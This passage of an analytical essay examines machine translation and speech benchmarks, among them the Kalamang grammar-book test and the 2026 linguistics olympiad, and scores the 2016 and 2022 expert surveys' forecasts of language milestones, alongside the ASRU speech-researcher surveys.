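The share of people is much larger than the share of languages, because around two dozen languages are the first languages of about half the world's population. By Google's figures, Bengali, Hausa, Gujarati, Kannada and Burmese together have about 460 million speakers. Those five are less than 0.1% of the world's languages, but almost 6% of people speak them. Good translation in the hundred largest languages would therefore reach most of humanity. Calculating an exact share would require a quality score and a speaker count for every language,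 and multilingual people would have to be counted only once. Many Tzotzil speakers, for instance, can use a Spanish system, though that doesn't help those who speak only Tzotzil.

Having many speakers doesn't guarantee much training data. Google's researchers collected more text in Scottish Gaelic, which has 50,000 speakers, than in Hausa, which has 70 million.

The survey asks what a rich laboratory could do in a year, and such a laboratory could also partly fix a lack of data. Meta has collected transcribed speech in over 300 languages, with an average of ten hours in each. Translating and checking the FLORES sentences took an average of 119 days per language. A company that wanted good Hausa translation could hire thousands of bilingual people, so Hausa's poor results in 2026 are only weak evidence that the task was not feasible.

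Money would help less with the smallest languages, which may have few people able to write, translate or check the text. Money might not be enough for speech either. Olufemi and colleagues used recordings from a collection with about 120 hours per language, and their best system still got almost a third of the words wrong. If the transcription milestone covers languages like these, a date before 2027 is hard to justify.

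## Can a machine learn a new language from one parallel text or from subtitled films?

By August 2026 a language model could solve short translation puzzles in unfamiliar languages well enough for a gold medal at a school olympiad. This result is the best evidence on the parallel-text milestone, which researchers in 2016 expected to take the longest of the five. It doesn't meet the milestone, which requires translating a whole text as well as a team of experts would. The film milestone was probably feasible by 2022 if the films have English subtitles, but it is unclear whether it has been met if the subtitles are in the new language.

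Both milestones rule out the millions of translated sentences in the new language that an ordinary translation system would learn from.

### The Kalamang experiment

The best-known experiment on learning a language from very little material uses Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua that hardly appears on the web. Tanzer and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials are a grammar book, a list of Kalamang words with English meanings, and 375 Kalamang sentences with translations. Language models had to translate new sentences with these materials in the prompt, the text a user sends with a request. A linguist who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials.

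The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 called chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation letter by letter. Software lists every run of one to six characters in both. Precision, P, is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. Recall counts for more:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

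An output with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50% scores about 52. A word with the right stem but the wrong ending still earns partial credit, so a poor translation can get a decent score.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, while the linguist scored 57.0. The models of the time couldn't process the whole book at once. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one prompt, was given the entire book and scored 59.1.

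A lead of two points over one person on about 50 short sentences could easily be chance. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its score had a standard deviation of about three points. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, describe the results of both experiments as worse than the human learner's. They may have meant a different measure, or translation into English, which is the direction the milestone requires.

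The human score is an unreliable standard too. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences. In Google's follow-up, the rater wasn't fluent in Kalamang and rated their own translations alongside the machine's.

### Explanations or examples?

A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks an object, and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and tested them on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the Google model. They used chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

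| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, word list and extra sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's example sentences, word list and extra sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

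For translation into English, the examples alone worked as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book led by 3.6 points, but the lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word labels. They could also predict a score from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, so the book's explanations may have helped mainly by adding a few words that the examples lacked.

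A small translation model from Meta, trained for about an hour on the book's example sentences, translated into Kalamang almost as well as Gemini did with the whole book. It scored 34.2, compared with Gemini's 34.4.

Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1. Its translations into Kalamang scored 44.7 on chrF with the grammar, 56.7 with the example sentences and 58.2 with both. They cite a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with a dictionary and example sentences than with the full grammar book.

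These results make the Kalamang experiment more relevant to the survey question, in which the machine gets no explanations at all.

### How a parallel document differs

The Kalamang materials still give a learner help that a bilingual document wouldn't. A linguist wrote the book to describe the grammar, chose examples that illustrate it, and matched each one to its translation. Many examples also have labels for every part of every word. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, which begins "bal se sorat na", the labels show that "bal" means dog, "sor" means fish and "-at" marks the object.

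To find the Kalamang word for fish, someone with only a parallel document in Kalamang and English would have to look for a word that appears wherever the English mentions fish, and then notice that it sometimes has an extra ending. With a word list, they wouldn't need to search this way.

The milestone is easier than the Kalamang test in one respect, because the survey's parallel document contains every word of the new text. Missing vocabulary seems to have been a major limit on the Kalamang scores.

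The team of experts is also easier to match than it sounds, because experts can't extract information that the document doesn't contain. Shaw and colleagues' test in Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around north-eastern Nigeria, shows how hard the work is even with better materials. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences into the language using a 373-page grammar and a dictionary, and GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences. Kanuri speakers then translated these versions, and others by native speakers, back into English. A judge who didn't know the source of each version chose the one closer to the original.

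On a scale where 100% is a native speaker's accuracy, the linguist scored 27%. GPT-4.1 scored 29% with example sentences and a dictionary, and 21% with the full grammar. These differences could easily be due to chance, so GPT-4.1 roughly matched one expert, and both did badly. A team with months to work would presumably do better than one linguist.

The Kanuri results also suggest that the Kalamang sentences were easy. When given example sentences, GPT-4.1 scored only 19 chrF on the Kanuri sentences that the linguist translated, which were longer and closer to everyday language.

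### Languages missing from the web

A newly discovered language has no web pages for a model to learn from. Kalamang had almost none when the benchmark began, but its grammar book is free online and newer models may have trained on it, so a high score could be partly due to memory.

Looking things up can greatly improve a model's score. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, the blogger yongzx tested GPT-5 Pro on the 2025 problems from the Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. With internet access, the model did very well because it could find material on the languages and even the official solutions. Without access, it got eight of 98 questions right.

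*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing models on the 2026 olympiad's problems before they were published. Two of the five were Rosetta Stone problems, in which the solver gets sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the rules and translates new sentences. The languages were Iquito, from Peru, and Komnzo, from Papua New Guinea.

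Members of the olympiad's jury graded the answers and explanations much as they grade students' work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have earned fourth place among 255 contestants. It got 15.5 points out of 20 for Iquito and 16 for Komnzo.

Claude may still have had some prior knowledge of the five languages. In a multiple-choice test, it picked out their real words 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when the researchers removed the languages' names and background from the problems, its automatic score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, a difference that chance could explain.

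The jury noticed that human contestants tended to build one compact analysis that covered all the data, while the models often explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. This weakness would matter more with a long document. The organisers had encouraged it by asking for a separate explanation each time. Still, none of the models whose answers the jury graded identified the element "-a-" in Komnzo sentences about the more distant past, and some students did.

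### Invented languages

Researchers can rule out prior knowledge by making up a language. Petty and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages from rules that build a sentence in both at once. They illustrate the method with English and Japanese:

verb phrase → ⟨verb + noun phrase, noun phrase + verb⟩

The rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes "hako wo akemasu". With all the rules and vocabulary in the prompt, GPT-5 was almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about as many as a human language would need, and also dropped on sentences of more than 20 words. The models tended to choose the wrong word, make one up or leave one untranslated.

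Discovering rules is the hardest part of the survey's task, and GPT-5 didn't have to do it in this test. But an answer counted only if it was exactly right, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that GPT-5 did much worse than people. They wrote a grammar book and dictionary for an invented language, Camlang, and GPT-5 answered 47% of questions in it correctly, compared with 87% for human learners.

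Older invented languages such as Klingon are less useful for this purpose, because fans have put a lot of material online, but they give a rough idea of how much parallel text a model needs. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model on translated sentences in eight of these languages. Interlingua borrows its vocabulary from European languages, so the model could translate it fairly well from the start. For Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, whose words resemble nothing familiar, scores stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens of training and then climbed steeply. The text on the Rosetta Stone is several times shorter than that. However, the survey doesn't limit the length of the parallel text, and a model can learn faster from a prompt than from training.

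A lab could also train a model to make better use of such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for various minor languages, and rewarded it for translations with a high chrF score. Its score for translation into Kalamang, which it had not trained on, rose from 25.6 to 34.6, and it also improved on four other unseen languages. Training the model to copy correct translations instead raised the Kalamang score only to 28.6 and made the model much worse at the other four. These scores are low, but the model was tiny by 2026 standards, so a rich lab with a year to work could probably do much better.

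### Scripts nobody can read

Attempts to decipher ancient scripts are a poor guide to the milestone, because the hardest cases have no parallel text. Adkins (2026) writes in *Cracking the code* that every successful decipherment relied on a bilingual text or a known related language. Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, has neither.

In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions from the ancient Indus civilization. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports a serious objection from Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, who ran the same code with Japanese and found that it could "read" a seal in Japanese too. With a parallel text, researchers could have checked a proposed reading against the translation.

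### A date for the parallel-text milestone

The evidence that this milestone was met before 2026 is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result in 2024 relied on a word list and labelled examples, and was compared with only one linguist's. The 2026 olympiad result is stronger evidence because the problems were new and the model had to find the rules itself. It makes 2026 a defensible date for short texts, especially since a lab could add specialised training.

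In December 2026, the milestone was still unproven for a long text in a difficult language. Olympiad writers design each problem so that a student can solve it in about an hour, but a real document may leave half the grammar unclear. A fair test would be to give a model and a team of field linguists the same unpublished document with its translation, then ask both to translate another text in that language.

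### Subtitled films

Whether a machine can learn a new language from subtitled films depends on the language of the subtitles. If the actors speak the new language and the subtitles are in English, a network can learn to turn the speech directly into English text without a transcript. Whisper (2022) learned partly this way and can translate speech from many languages into English.

Whisper's training differed slightly from the survey's task because it also included transcripts in many of the same languages. Film subtitles are harder to learn from in some ways, since they often shorten the dialogue and don't always line up with the speech. But unlimited films would provide far more material than Whisper had for most languages, and the milestone has no quality standard. If this is what the question means, the task was very probably feasible by 2022.

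Suppose the actors speak English and the subtitles are in the new language. Software could transcribe the English and match it to the subtitles, producing ordinary training data for text translation, much like the film subtitles CUBBITT was trained on. But the training data would include no speech in the new language, so the machine would have to guess how the written words sound. A translation system might still recover the meaning of a misspelling like "vas komt als nekstes", which Meta's speech recognition produced for German, but it would fail on many sentences with that many errors, and it would do worse with a language whose spelling is irregular.

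If the speech and the subtitles are both in the new language, a machine could learn to transcribe it very well, but translating it would be much harder. Google's *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* deals with a similar problem in text, and compares translation without parallel text to the study of Etruscan. About 13,000 Etruscan inscriptions survive, and scholars have worked out the words for one to ten, except that they can't agree which of two words means four and which means six. A film of someone counting horses could settle that. It would help less with words like "although", for which the machine would have to rely on patterns it had learned from other languages.

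None of these systems did the film task as the survey describes it, so any date is an inference from related work. The literal wording, "subtitles in the new language", fits the harder versions better. For those, a rough translation system seems plausible by 2026, but the evidence isn't strong enough to count the milestone as met. If the question instead means an ordinary foreign film with English subtitles, 2022 or earlier is a reasonable date.

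## How accurate were the forecasts?

The 2016 forecasts for the three main milestones were fairly accurate. Measured against the best-supported dates for when the milestones were met, the aggregate forecasts were within about a year, and the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing were off by one to three years. The 2022 medians were three or four years too late, even though the respondents had seen six more years of progress. A stricter reading of the milestones makes the 2022 forecasts look better and the 2016 forecasts look worse.

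### Two published gradings

Two people published gradings of the 2016 survey in 2023, both using the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks and judged that machines had met ten of them by February 2023. The ten included transcription, but not translation, reading aloud or the two harder language tasks.

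The transcription verdict relied on Whisper, which OpenAI had found to be almost as accurate as professional transcribers. Levermore therefore thought it very likely that Whisper regularly did as well as a typical person. This inference is reasonable for ordinary recordings, but the milestone specifies accents and noise. One reader of the grading tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents and thought a typical person would have done slightly better.

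For translation, Levermore asked three friends who were fluent in two languages, one of whom had taken a university module in translation. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI, although they found AI fine for most uses. They are nearly the right people to ask, but they were judging their own ability, and nobody compared their translations with a machine's. Levermore also noted that *Le Monde* had journalists edit the machine-assisted translations in its English edition, and that another organisation still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese with AI's help. A newspaper's standard is far above the survey's. The students' standard is closer, but Levermore acknowledged that an employer may keep paying people for a while after machines catch up.

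The other grading is Alexander's June 2023 essay, which dates transcription to 2022 and gives no date for translation or reading aloud. Alexander counts transcription among six tasks that arrived earlier than the 2016 respondents expected. He calls dating such milestones "hard and subjective" and doesn't explain the individual verdicts.

In a second table in the same essay, Alexander grades the 2022 survey but gives no date for transcription, and he doesn't explain the change. The omission makes the 2022 forecasts look more accurate. He counts nine tasks that arrived earlier than the respondents expected, and transcription would have been a tenth.

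The two gradings aren't independent, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's. Later evidence mostly supports both gradings. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first system with a good case for having met the translation milestone, a few weeks after Levermore's February cut-off.

### Errors in years

The table compares the 2016 forecasts with the best-supported date for each milestone. "Late" means the forecast date was later than the actual one. The brackets show how the error changes across the range of defensible dates.

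| Milestone | Best-supported date | Error of the 2016 aggregate | Error of the 2016 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | None (1 year late to 1 year early) | 1 year early (none to 2 years early) |
| Transcription | 2023 (2022 to 2025) | 1 year late (2 years late to 1 year early) | 3 years late (4 years to 1 year late) |
| Reading aloud, short and neutral | 2024 (2022 to 2025) | 1 year late (3 years late to none) | 2 years late (4 years to 1 year late) |
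| Reading aloud, long and dramatic | 2027 or later | At least 2 years early | At least 1 year early |
| Parallel text, short texts only | 2026 | 7 years late | 10 years late |
| Films with English subtitles | 2022 or earlier | At least 4 years late | At least 4 years late |

If short readings count, the average error for the three main milestones is about eight months for the aggregate forecasts and two years for the medians. The difference comes mostly from transcription, where the aggregate includes the more optimistic people who were asked for probabilities. The choice of measure therefore affects whether the 2016 respondents appear accurate or appear to have underestimated progress in speech.

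The choice of summary can also change the direction of the error. If machines met the transcription milestone only in 2025, the aggregate was a year too early and the median a year too late. For translation, the aggregate matched the best estimate of when machines met the milestone, while the median was a year too early.

The two summaries also ordered the milestones differently. The aggregate put transcription just before translation, as the best-supported dates do, while the median put translation three years before transcription. All these dates are so uncertain that neither order means much.

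The forecasts for the harder tasks have the largest errors, but those errors are also the least certain. The parallel-text forecast was off by seven years only if short olympiad puzzles count as texts. If they don't, the forecast isn't due until 2033 and it is too early to score. The film forecast was at least four years late if the subtitles are in English. If they are in the new language, machines may not have met the milestone by the end of 2026, which would make the forecast slightly early.

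### Scoring the probabilities

An error in years uses only the date at which the forecast reaches 50%. The Brier score uses the probability given for a particular date. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the task was feasible by that date and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. Levermore averaged the score over all 32 tasks and got 0.21.

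Because of the survey's one-year rule for feasibility, Levermore treated anything a lab had publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, about 5.5 years after the survey. The forecast to score is therefore the probability of feasibility within 5.5 years.

The median answers for translation were a 10% chance after 3 years, 50% after 7 and 90% after 15. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 2.6 years comes close, at 11%, 50% and 93%. With a shape of 3, the formula for the curve simplifies to

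F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), with x = t/2.6

At 5.5 years x is 2.115, so the probability is 1 − 0.1206 × 5.353, or about 35%.

For transcription, the medians were 5, 10 and 20 years. A curve with a shape of 4 and a scale of 2.7 years gives 12%, 51% and 94% at those points. Its formula has one more term in the brackets, x³/6. At 5.5 years, x is 2.037, so the probability is 1 − 0.1304 × 6.521, or about 15%.

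Levermore didn't fit curves. The grading rounds each forecast down to the last probability that respondents had already reached, so both tasks got 10%.

| Forecast for 5.5 years | Probability | Score if met | Score if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, from the curve | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Translation, rounded down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Transcription, from the curve | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
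| Transcription, rounded down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Rounding down unfairly penalises the forecasters, as Levermore warned, but only on tasks that machines had achieved. For transcription, it raises the penalty from 0.72 to 0.81. For tasks not yet achieved, it lowers the penalty. Respondents gave translation roughly a one-in-three chance, so if that milestone is judged unmet, their penalty should be 0.12, but rounding reduces it to almost nothing.

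Since 22 of the 32 tasks were unmet, the two effects nearly cancel. Drawing straight lines between the median answers, instead of rounding down, gives an overall score of 0.22. The rounding therefore affects the score for a single milestone much more than the overall score.

The verdicts affect the overall score more. If transcription is judged unmet in February 2023, as the best estimate of 2023 would suggest, the score improves from 0.21 to 0.19. If translation is judged met, it worsens to 0.24. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed the verdicts on two other tasks, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

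A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew only that machines would achieve ten of the 32 tasks, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21 too, though nobody knew that number in 2016. The respondents did know something about which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random gives a worse score, 0.27 on average over all possible shuffles. Levermore got 0.31 from a single shuffle, which exaggerates how much they knew.

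### The ten-year forecasts

The 2016 probabilities for ten years ahead could be checked only in mid-2026, too late for either grading. If translation and transcription were feasible by then, the medians that AI Impacts published, 50% and 65%, score 0.25 and 0.12 respectively. Reading aloud scores 0.25 either way, because its median was 50%. The average for the three is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The improvement comes entirely from transcription, and if a stricter judge counts that milestone as unmet, the average becomes 0.31.

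The two harder tasks, forecast at 30% for films and 20% for the parallel text, can change the result even more. The average score over all five forecasts is 0.15 if neither task was met, which is quite good, and 0.35 if both were, which is much worse than forecasting 50% throughout. Whether they were met depends on which language the subtitles are in and whether an olympiad puzzle counts as a text.

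### The 2022 survey

The median respondent in 2022 expected all three main milestones to be met in 2027. Based on the best-supported dates for when they were met, that was three years too late for translation and short readings, and four years too late for transcription. The 2027 forecast for reading aloud could still be right for long performances.

The transcription forecast was the most clearly wrong. The median answer was five years, but OpenAI released Whisper only weeks after the survey closed. A good answer in the summer of 2022 would have been about one year, or even zero.

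The 2016 median forecast for transcription was a wait of ten years, which was three years too long. The 2022 median was a wait of five years, which was four years too long, so its error was larger both in years and as a share of the forecast wait. For translation, the 2016 median was one year too early and the 2022 median was three years too late.

The 2023 survey is harder to score because its chart gives only approximate dates for the language milestones. But transcription was probably already feasible by October 2023, so any forecast of a later date was too late.

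### Did respondents give the same wait whatever the year?

Alexander suggests that researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, and that they give the same number from one survey to the next. The idea comes from Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. For example, researchers might say six years for a "hard but not impossible" task in both 2016 and 2022. If the task were then achieved in 2023, the 2016 forecast would look much better than the 2022 one, even though neither group knew when it would happen.

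If forecasters had simply predicted the same wait in both surveys, every forecast date would have moved six years later. Alexander found a median shift of three years across all 32 tasks, half that amount. The language milestones fit a constant wait less well. Only translation, which moved four years later, comes close, and the date for the parallel text moved earlier.

The answers do look like round guesses, though. In 2016 the median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including transcription, reading aloud and subtitled films. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including all three main language milestones. So many different tasks, from folding laundry to transcribing speech, are unlikely to have had the same expected date. Respondents seem to have had a standard answer for moderately difficult tasks, and that answer fell from ten years to five. This modified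 version of Alexander's explanation fits the data better than one in which the wait stays constant.

The 2023 results are also evidence against the idea that expected waits stay constant. Grace and colleagues found that the expected waits for all five language tasks fell by similar amounts in 14 months, though chance could explain most of the falls. A general change of mood after ChatGPT's release would produce similar falls across tasks, but separate news about each task probably would not, since ChatGPT launched as a text system and had little to do with synthetic voices.

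A survey from between 2016 and 2022 would help test these explanations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran in 2019, but AI Impacts warns that they reworded many of the questions, so a change in the answers could come from the new wording.

### Or did they read the questions strictly?

The 2022 respondents may instead have known what machines could do and thought it wasn't enough. Asking about a task suggests that it is unsolved. A researcher who had seen an accurate transcript from a system like Whisper might have assumed the question meant something harder, such as transcribing speech in a crowded room with echoes. Respondents could have answered zero, and a few did for some tasks, but most people would find that an odd answer to a question about the future.

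Alexander tested this using tasks that no machine had done when the survey closed. By his account, ChatGPT met five of them about three months later, though the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. A strict reading of the milestones can't easily explain such long forecasts, unless respondents would also have rejected ChatGPT's answers and essays as not good enough. Some might have. Levermore at first judged that ChatGPT had not met the essay milestone, because a history teacher had given two of its essays below-average marks.

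Whisper is a similar but less clear test for transcription. OpenAI released it in September and must have been working on it during the survey, so transcription may already have been feasible by the survey's definition when people answered.

A strict reading of the milestone is more plausible for translation than for transcription or reading aloud. By 2022 researchers had years of experience with machine translation's failures, and the forecast date for translation moved the most of the three. Reading aloud already had a strict standard in 2016, which left less room to raise it, and its date moved by only a year. But the pattern is weak, because transcription's date also moved by only a year, even though its wording is vague about noise and accents and so left room for a stricter standard.

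If the strict reading is right, the 2022 forecasts of 2027 could prove accurate for both milestones, because no system has passed a test with a long dramatic reading and people may still transcribe better than machines in echoing rooms. But the 2016 survey used the same wording, so the strict reading makes its forecasts too early. Its aggregate date for transcription, for example, would be at least three years too early if the task does not become feasible until 2027. Calling both surveys accurate would require reading the questions loosely for 2016 and strictly for 2022, which would be inconsistent.

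The most likely explanation is that many respondents wrote a round number without thinking hard about the task, and some of those who did think about it set a high bar. The two groups can't be told apart from the published medians. A follow-up question about what the best current system could do would have separated them.

### What three or five events can show

A calibrated median is as likely to be too early as too late. Of the three main milestones, transcription and short readings came before their 2016 median dates and translation came after. Calibrated forecasts would produce a two-to-one split three times in four by chance. Even if the two harder tasks also count as met early, making the split four to one, calibrated forecasts would produce one at least that uneven, in either direction, about three times in eight.

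Those calculations treat the five milestones as independent, but they are closely linked and are closer to one or two independent tests than to five. Recent translation systems, Whisper and several of the best synthetic voices all use transformers, which researchers introduced a year after the 2016 survey, and all improved when developers trained larger networks on more data from the web. A respondent who underestimated those two developments would have predicted too late a date for every language task, and one lucky guess about them could have made all five forecasts look accurate.

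A single Brier score is even noisier. Suppose 35% was exactly the right probability for translation within 5.5 years. The forecaster would then have a 65% chance of scoring 0.12 and a 35% chance of scoring 0.42, so the worse score would not be evidence of a mistake.

The three main milestones don't show that respondents could tell which tasks machines would do sooner. The 2016 aggregate forecasts for them were all between 7.8 and 9 years. A forecast of eight years for all three would have been right about translation and short readings and a year late on transcription, slightly better than the aggregates. Across all 32 tasks in 2022, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected machines to do the tasks and the actual order.

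*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested that the milestones due within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". The five language milestones provide hardly any, because each respondent dated only four of the 32 tasks and so, on average, fewer than one of the five. A researcher who was exactly right about transcription may have understood speech recognition well, or may have written a round number that happened to be correct.

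## Did speech specialists predict better than AI researchers at large?

Speech researchers probably did not predict better than AI researchers at large. In both 2015 and 2021, they expected machines to match human transcribers in 2030. AI researchers at large gave earlier dates for a similar task, and those dates now look more accurate. The speech researchers' best forecast of transcription may be their first, from 1997, though much of its accuracy was probably luck.

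### Five surveys at one workshop

These forecasts come from ASRU, a workshop on automatic speech recognition that the engineering society IEEE holds every two years. Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield first surveyed its attendees in 1997 and has repeated the survey every six years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports all five rounds. Respondents read a list of statements about the future and give the year they expect each to come true, or answer "never". The list grew from 12 statements in 1997 to 30 in 2015.

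| Survey | Respondents | Median year, first 12 statements | Years from survey | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that nearly half of the attendees took part in each of the first two surveys. The response rate in the surveys of AI researchers was only 15% to 21%. The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that the workshop decided not to publish them, for fear of discouraging funding agencies. They appeared only in 2005, with the 2003 results.

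The 2021 workshop took place online, and only 21 people answered. The median is the eleventh answer in order, and its 97% confidence interval runs from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixth-latest. A "never" share of zero is also uncertain, because if 13% of all speech researchers believed that a statement would never come true, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in 20.

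### The future recedes, then approaches

In the 12 years between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted date for the original statements moved 18 years later. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the predicted advances seemed no nearer than before. The 2009 survey found no correlation between optimism and years of work on speech.

By 2015 the expected wait had fallen from 19 years to 10. In their 2016 paper *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer suggested two causes: Apple's launch of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing use of deep neural networks. The neural networks were a good technical reason to shorten forecasts. Moore's timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records that Microsoft used one in 2011 to cut errors on Switchboard telephone calls by a third, to 18.5%. The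 2009 respondents could not have known about that result.

Respondents favored round numbers in these surveys, as in the AI-wide ones. In both 1997 and 2003, the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this was "valid 25 years ago, and will remain valid for the next 25 years". In 2021 the median was exactly 2025 for seven of the 30 statements and exactly 2030 for another seven. The 2030 group included automatic court transcripts, voice control in cars and airline bookings by phone, which are unlikely to all have the same expected date.

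### Transcribing as accurately as a person

Four of the statements are close to the translation and speech milestones. The table gives the median year for each, with the share of "never" answers in brackets.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
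| Telephones that translate between callers | – | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
| Voice translation as good as a human interpreter | – | – | – | 2050 (15%) | 2036 (0%) |
| Ten-minute phone call with an undetected machine | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |

The medians count "never" as later than any date, so a rise in "never" answers pushes them back. In 1997 the median for transcription was the date by which 55% of those who named a year expected it. In 2003 the share of "never" answers was twice as high, and the median was the date by which 62% of those who named a year expected it. Part of the median's move from 2020 to 2030 therefore came from the increase in "never" answers.

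The median is a better guide than the mean to what most respondents believed, and the two give different impressions. Moore reports that the mean date for transcription moved earlier between the first two surveys, from 2046 to 2039. But the mean leaves out the "never" answers, and a few extreme dates dominate it. One person in 1997 answered 3001, which raised the mean of about 74 dates by 13 years. An answer of 3827 in 2003 raised that year's mean by about 21 years.

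The statement resembles the AI-wide transcription milestone but differs in three ways. It compares the machine with an average transcriber, who is presumably more accurate than a typical person. It doesn't mention accents or noise, which makes it easier to satisfy. And it has to "become true", whereas the milestone only has to be feasible. The ASRU survey also lets respondents who think machines have already caught up give a date in the past.

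Judging by the tests described earlier, machines probably matched the average transcriber between 2023 and 2025. If so, the 1997 median of 2020 was three to five years too early, and the forecasts of 2030 were five to seven years too late. The 1997 median is closer if the true date is before 2025, the midpoint between the two forecast dates.

AI researchers at large predicted better than speech researchers surveyed at about the same time. In 2016, their aggregate forecast for transcription was 2024 and their median was 2026, while the speech researchers' forecast a year earlier was 2030. In 2022, the AI researchers' median was 2027, three years earlier than the speech researchers' median in 2021. The higher human standard could explain some of the difference, but is less likely to explain all six years between 2024 and 2030. Random variation could also account for a year or two, since only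 33 people gave dates for the AI-wide survey's milestone in 2016.

Specialists may also have applied a stricter standard. In 2015, respondents named overlapping speech and competing noise as unsolved problems for captions, home devices and cars. Someone who required a machine to match a human transcriber on a recording of a noisy dinner party could still reasonably defend a forecast of 2030.

Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, was more optimistic than the workshop. According to Moore's timeline, he said in January 2016 that speech recognition would reach parity with humans within three years. Microsoft announced parity on telephone calls that October. Huang knew more than most about what Microsoft was building, but Microsoft chose the test and announced the result itself, so this isn't an independent check of his forecast.

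### Was the 1997 forecast skill or luck?

One reason to suspect luck is that the same respondents did badly on most of the other statements. They expected more than half of new PCs to come with dictation by 2000 and most automated telephone services to accept speech by 2002. The 2021 respondents put those dates at 2020 and 2021. For the undetected phone call, the other original statement about human-level performance, the earlier respondents' median of 2050 was probably about 25 years too late.

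The errors on dictation and telephone services are excusable because those statements are about what people buy and use. The first commercial programs for dictating continuous speech came out in 1997, and participants at that year's workshop distinguished between having dictation on a PC and wanting to use it. A researcher could judge the technology well and still be wrong about whether people would use it. But the forecast for the phone-call statement was also far off, and that statement is about what a machine can do.

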